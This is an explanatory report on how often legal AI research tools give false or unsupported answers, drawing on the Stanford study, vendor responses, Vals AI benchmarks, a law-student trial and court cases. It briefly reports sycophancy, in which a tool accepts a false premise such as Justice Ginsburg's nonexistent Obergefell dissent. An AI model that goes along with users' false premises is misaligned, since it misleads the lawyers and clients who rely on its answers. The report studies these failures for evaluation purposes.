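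An inapplicable authority is a document that covers the right subject but does not govern the question, because it comes from the wrong court, concerns a different statute or is out of date. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from the overruled *Casey* decision. The correct answer was rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to satisfy. This answer came from a trial run and is not in the study's results, but the study lists the same mistake by Ask Practical Law AI. That tool cited three articles in support, all of which discuss the end of *Casey*, including one whose title mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*.

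Reasoning errors occur when the tool finds relevant material but misreads it. The researchers' example is *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over virtual property in the online game *Second Life*. The court wrote that Linden, the defendant, had announced that it would recognize players' intellectual property rights in what they created. Westlaw's answer stated that the court had recognized those rights.

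Westlaw's answers also stated the opposite of several holdings. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a lender that takes over the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered "any part" of the property it lost. The Court held that it has not, because the property the lender lost was money. Westlaw's answer gave the opposite rule and cited *Robers* for it. In two other cases, Westlaw presented a trial court's ruling as the law although the higher court had reversed it. The tool may have mistaken each opinion's description of the lower court's ruling for its holding. Westlaw also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

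Reasoning errors contributed to about 40 of Westlaw's 66 hallucinated answers, which is more than Lexis+ AI's total number of hallucinated answers. Better search would therefore help Westlaw less than it would help Lexis+ AI, whose most common problem was retrieval.

Sycophancy was rare in the test. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw each accurately answered 16 of the 22 false-premise questions, and GPT-4 did so for 20, although an older version had accepted most of the false premises about dissents in the first study. In a trial run, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell* and, according to Stanford HAI, attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright. The low shares in the table partly reflect the choice of questions, since only about a tenth had a false premise, and nearly half of those premises were absurd, such as the theft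 of sunlight.

Several causes of error can combine in one answer. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It answered with *Luther v. Locke*, a real case from a federal court in Virginia. The search probably picked this case because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short court order used the word "judge" nine times. The answer then implied that a Judge Ellis had written the order, which contradicted the answer's own first sentence. The order was written by Judge Brinkema. The case was also not notable, since only one later decision outside its own proceedings had cited it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both of the test's questions about Wilgarten, while Westlaw and GPT-4 hallucinated on neither.

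### Real citations that do not support the answer

*Luther v. Locke* exists and the citation was correct, so in that narrow sense the answer was free of hallucinated citations, as LexisNexis had advertised. Magesh and colleagues object that by this standard a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question and still be "hallucination-free".

A lawyer can expose an invented case fairly easily by looking up the citation and finding nothing, or a different case, as Avianca's lawyers did in the *Mata* affair. An error about a real case is harder to find, because the link works, the name matches, and the subject is often right. The lawyer has to read the opinion, work out whether the passage states the holding or only describes someone's argument, and check whether the rule is still good law.

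The usual warning signs can fail to reveal an error. In the trial run on abortion law, Lexis+ AI linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overruled and which carried a positive symbol in Shepard's. But *Reynolds* described the test from *Casey*, which was no longer law. Another Lexis+ AI answer relied on a California case called *Arturo D.* to state when police may search a car for a driver's identification. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* on this point. A reader who opened *Lopez* would soon notice the error, but one who saw only that it was a recent California case on the right subject would probably feel reassured.

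Stanford HAI suggests that citing a real case that does not support the answer may be even more harmful than inventing one. The study did not test this by watching lawyers use the tools. Its main results also combine false answers with correct answers that have bad citations, so they do not show how common the latter were. A link to a real case at least takes the reader to the text that exposes the mistake, which an invented citation cannot do.

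The researchers repeatedly saw Westlaw state a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. One question concerned the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which lets a court hearing a request for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related claims for damages. Westlaw described the doctrine correctly, then added an exception with no citation. The wording of the exception appeared only in the search results below the answer, in a Missouri appeals court opinion that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue.

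The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its text first and added citations afterward, leaving out any case that KeyCite had red-flagged as bad law. If so, the filter removed bad cases from the citations but left statements based on them in the answer. A lawyer would then be unable to trace the statements most likely to be false to a source.

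## How the vendors answered, and what other evidence shows

Both vendors disputed the second study within days of its release. One of their objections led to a new round of tests. Others rely on internal data that the companies have not made public.

### The dispute over the first version

Stanford released the first version of the paper on May 23, 2024. It compared Lexis+ AI with GPT-4 and Ask Practical Law AI, but left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the Thomson Reuters product that searches case law. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported that critics found this unfair. One critic, Greg Lambert, chief knowledge services officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool the paper's question about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI had got this question wrong, but the Westlaw tool correctly replied that she had not dissented.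 One correct answer is weak evidence of an error rate, but it suggested that the paper's example was a poor guide to Thomson Reuters's main research product.

LawNext also objected to the paper's quotation of Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, as saying that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The paper used the quotation twice, but Dahn had been talking about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not yet tested. In the same interview he said that the company therefore did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". His claim was about invented authorities, so a test that also counts misread cases cannot directly refute it. The researchers later found the Westlaw tool citing a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, but they give no separate rate for invented authorities.

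In a statement printed in full in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, Thomson Reuters says that researching cases and statutes is not the "intended use" of Ask Practical Law AI. Daniel Ho replied that his team had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and that the company had refused. Magesh and colleagues add that Thomson Reuters markets the Practical Law database for general legal research. The comparison was still unequal, but Thomson Reuters could have made it equal by giving the team access to the Westlaw tool.

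Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford HAI Tests Westlaw But the GenAI Results Look Worse* (2024), an updated paper was out by May 30, a few days before the June 3 version. The new results supported only half of the company's objection. The spring 2024 Westlaw tool was accurate 42% of the time, about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often (33%). 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024) called the updated research "rigorous and insightful", although the blog, which Lambert co-founded, had criticized the first version.

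### Thomson Reuters' 90% accuracy rate

Replying for Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that internal tests showed AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate, "based on how our customers use it". The company had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Dahn suggested that Stanford had found more errors partly because it asked types of questions that the company rarely or never sees.

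Thomson Reuters's 90% and Stanford's 42% may not measure the same thing. Stanford didn't count incomplete answers as accurate, and they made up a quarter of Westlaw's total. If Thomson Reuters counts any answer without an error as accurate, the comparable Stanford figure is 67%, or 56% if incomplete answers are left out altogether, and both are still far below 90%.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is not an estimate of how often lawyers get false answers in everyday use. They made the questions hard because lawyers most need research on hard questions, and because the vendors had claimed to have solved the problem of hallucinations. False answers to hard questions are enough to refute that claim. The researchers also point out that only the vendors know what customers ask, and that what lawyers ask depends on how reliable they believe the tools to be.

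Unusual questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Westlaw tool hallucinated on 9 of the 20 questions about well-known legal rules. If its true error rate on such questions were 10%, the chance of nine or more errors would be less than 1 in 10,000. Experienced lawyers may seldom ask about rules they learned in law school, so these questions could be unusual too. The graders probably also applied different standards. Stanford counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement, which put Westlaw's long answers at a disadvantage.

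Thomson Reuters could settle much of this by publishing its test. Readers would need to know how the company drew the questions from its customers' searches, whether a correct answer with a bad citation counted as accurate, how it treated refusals, which version of the product it tested, and how often the first two lawyers disagreed. They would also need enough of the answers to regrade a sample. The number of questions matters less, since even 300 would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The Stanford team has released a random half of its questions, answers and grades, and holds back the rest to keep it out of future models' training data.

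In August, Dahn (2024) argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that a single error rate mixes harmless mistakes with serious ones. He considers a wrong reference in a correct answer low-risk, because a researcher who reads the case will notice. He also considers a stray false sentence low-risk when it contradicts the rest of the answer. He reports that entirely wrong answers are "quite rare" in the company's tests, but concedes that reading the cited sources does not always expose them. Customers had by then submitted more than 1.5 million questions. If the 90% accuracy rate held for all of them, about 150,000 answers would have been inaccurate.

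### LexisNexis and "hallucination-free" links

LexisNexis's product had the best results, but Jeff Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer for North America and the UK, said its own analysis "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination". He did not give a number. He also said an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. The researchers agree that their results do not cover the newer version.

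LexisNexis also used the study as advertising. Its post on the first version highlights that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. The critics had called that comparison unfair. Lexis+ AI was accurate only about one and a half times as often as the Westlaw tool.

The post says that the company's promise is "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", and that no generative AI tool can be 100% accurate. Read this way, the promise is true almost by design, because a citation can link only to a document in the database. Pfeifer explained that a citation without a link is one the company could not validate. Magesh and colleagues reject this meaning of "hallucination-free" as too narrow. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025. Those citations would break the promise only if they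 were linked, and the researchers do not say whether they were.

The wider definition has gained support since then, including from the other vendor. Dahn prefers the word "errors" to "hallucinations" because customers worry about real cases that do not fit the question at least as much as about invented ones. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter standard, "legal warrant". Under it, a cited authority must exist, which is all a working link establishes, and must also apply in the right jurisdiction, be current, have the legal status that the system gives it, and support the claim.

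### Independent benchmarks

The most substantial later test of legal research tools comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a report of October 2025, six large law firms helped to write 200 questions about US law along with model answers. Three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. So did lawyers who could use any research tool without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing where it came from, and the overall score combined three grades:

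score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × quality of sources + 0.1 × presentation

The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal tools averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. ChatGPT could search the web, whereas GPT-4 had answered from memory in the Stanford study. The legal tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. All the participants except ChatGPT did markedly worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

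The Vals AI report compares the tools with lawyers working without AI, which the Stanford study did not do. Lawyers also give wrong or incomplete answers, so a tool's error rate is easier to interpret alongside theirs. The lawyers did receive fewer scores of zero than the AI products, and Vals AI thinks they lost points partly because their answers were short.

An accuracy of 80% does not imply a hallucination rate of 20%, because graders could give partial credit. Under the test's weights, a correct and well-presented answer whose citations do not support it could score 60%, while Stanford would have counted it as hallucinated. The test also did not include research to support a particular argument, the kind of request that led to the invented cases in *Mata*.

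Its greatest weakness is that Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. The company's February 2025 report covered seven tasks other than legal research, such as summarizing documents. Thomson Reuters entered its CoCounsel assistant in four of them, and it beat the lawyers in all four. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from everything except legal research, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vals AI then moved legal research to the October report, and the vendors that had signed up for that task dropped out. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. Vendors with low scores have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores may make the field look better than it is.

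More recent tests by Vals AI cover general-purpose models. Its *Immigration Bench* has 262 questions on US immigration law, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score in October 2026, at 75%. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a test of 23 models on everyday civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, and did better at explaining the law. Neither test measures how reliable Lexis or Westlaw products are.

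### An experiment with law students

Benchmarks measure the quality of a tool's output, but lawyers can correct that output before they use it. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI and their colleagues instead studied the work people finished. In their randomized trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), law students completed six assignments, such as drafting an email to a client, with one of two AI tools or with none. One was Vincent AI, a RAG product from the legal research company vLex. The other was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

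In a study of 127 students, Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work on four of six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Productivity rose on five of the six, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

The tools differed more in their errors. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* makes the stronger claim that Vincent AI reduced hallucinations, though it may mean compared with o1-preview.

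This study gives better evidence than the Stanford study does of whether a legal database makes the final product safer. It doesn't measure the tool's own error rate, because the students could remove mistakes before handing in their work. It also involved students rather than practicing lawyers, and it didn't include either of the vendors that Stanford tested.

### Court records

Mistakes that nobody removes can reach the courts. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, contained more than 2,000 court decisions involving material invented by AI. Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves.

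The total shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. It also depends on what judges and opponents notice, so it is more likely to miss real cases that don't support the argument they're cited for than invented cases.

One decision shows that such errors also occur in products later than those Stanford tested. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *U.S. v. Farris* on briefs that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left the checking to his staff. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers also reportedly used legal research tools, among others,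 to prepare a faulty filing. When lawyers combine several tools, however, the record may not show which one introduced an error. Such cases show that a product can fail in practice, but they can't establish how often, because a single failure is consistent with an error rate of either 30% or 0.3%.

### The products that lawyers use now

Lawyers can no longer buy the spring 2024 versions of the products that Stanford tested. LexisNexis describes *Lexis+ with Protégé* as "formerly Lexis+ AI" and expanded it again in October 2026. LLRX names the August 2025 version of CoCounsel as the newer Thomson Reuters product. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) also presented Thomson, its own language model for legal, tax and regulatory work.

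The 17% and 33% figures are out of date, and neither company appears to have published an error rate for these successors. They are probably more accurate than the 2024 versions, since the underlying models have improved so much, and the Vals AI results suggest the same for smaller competitors. But nobody outside the companies can say how much more accurate the successors are.

### Public benchmarks and the cost of checking

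Magesh and colleagues consider the need for rigorous public benchmarks the most important implication of their results. They oppose leaving the testing to vendors, because vendor-led audits of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious problems. Their model is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's test of facial recognition products. Private testing by law firms does not meet the need either. Paul Weiss, for example, evaluated the legal assistant Harvey but published no numbers.

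Thomson Reuters also called for independent testing and proposed a consortium with Stanford. By August 2024, Dahn reported that the company was taking part in two benchmarking efforts. The experience of Vals AI suggests that getting vendors to publish their results is harder than finding good questions and careful graders. Paul Weiss and five other firms supplied the questions, but the largest vendors stayed out of the published results. Lawyers will not learn what they most need to know from a benchmark if vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores. Law firms could change this by refusing to buy tools without published results.

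Until then, lawyers have to check the answers themselves, which the researchers think undercuts the time saved. Dahn agrees that even at an error rate of 1%, "100% of answers need to be checked", because the user cannot know which ones are wrong. But he thinks the tool still saves time, because lawyers have to read the cases anyway and it finds them sooner and points out issues they might have missed.

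The student trial gives some idea of how much time is available for additional checking. If productivity means output per hour, a gain of 38% lets someone do the same work in about 72% of the time. Additional checking would cancel that gain only if it took more than about 28% of the original time. For a gain of 115%, the limit is about 53%. These limits cover only checking beyond what the students had already done, and a brief for a court needs more checking than an email to a client.

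The researchers' argument is strongest against using an answer as a finished product. A lawyer who wants to paste it into a brief must verify every sentence, including some on points they would not otherwise have researched. The argument is weaker when the lawyer uses the answer as a guide to what to read. Magesh and colleagues recommend a similar use, describing the tools as most valuable for "the first step of legal research rather than the last word".
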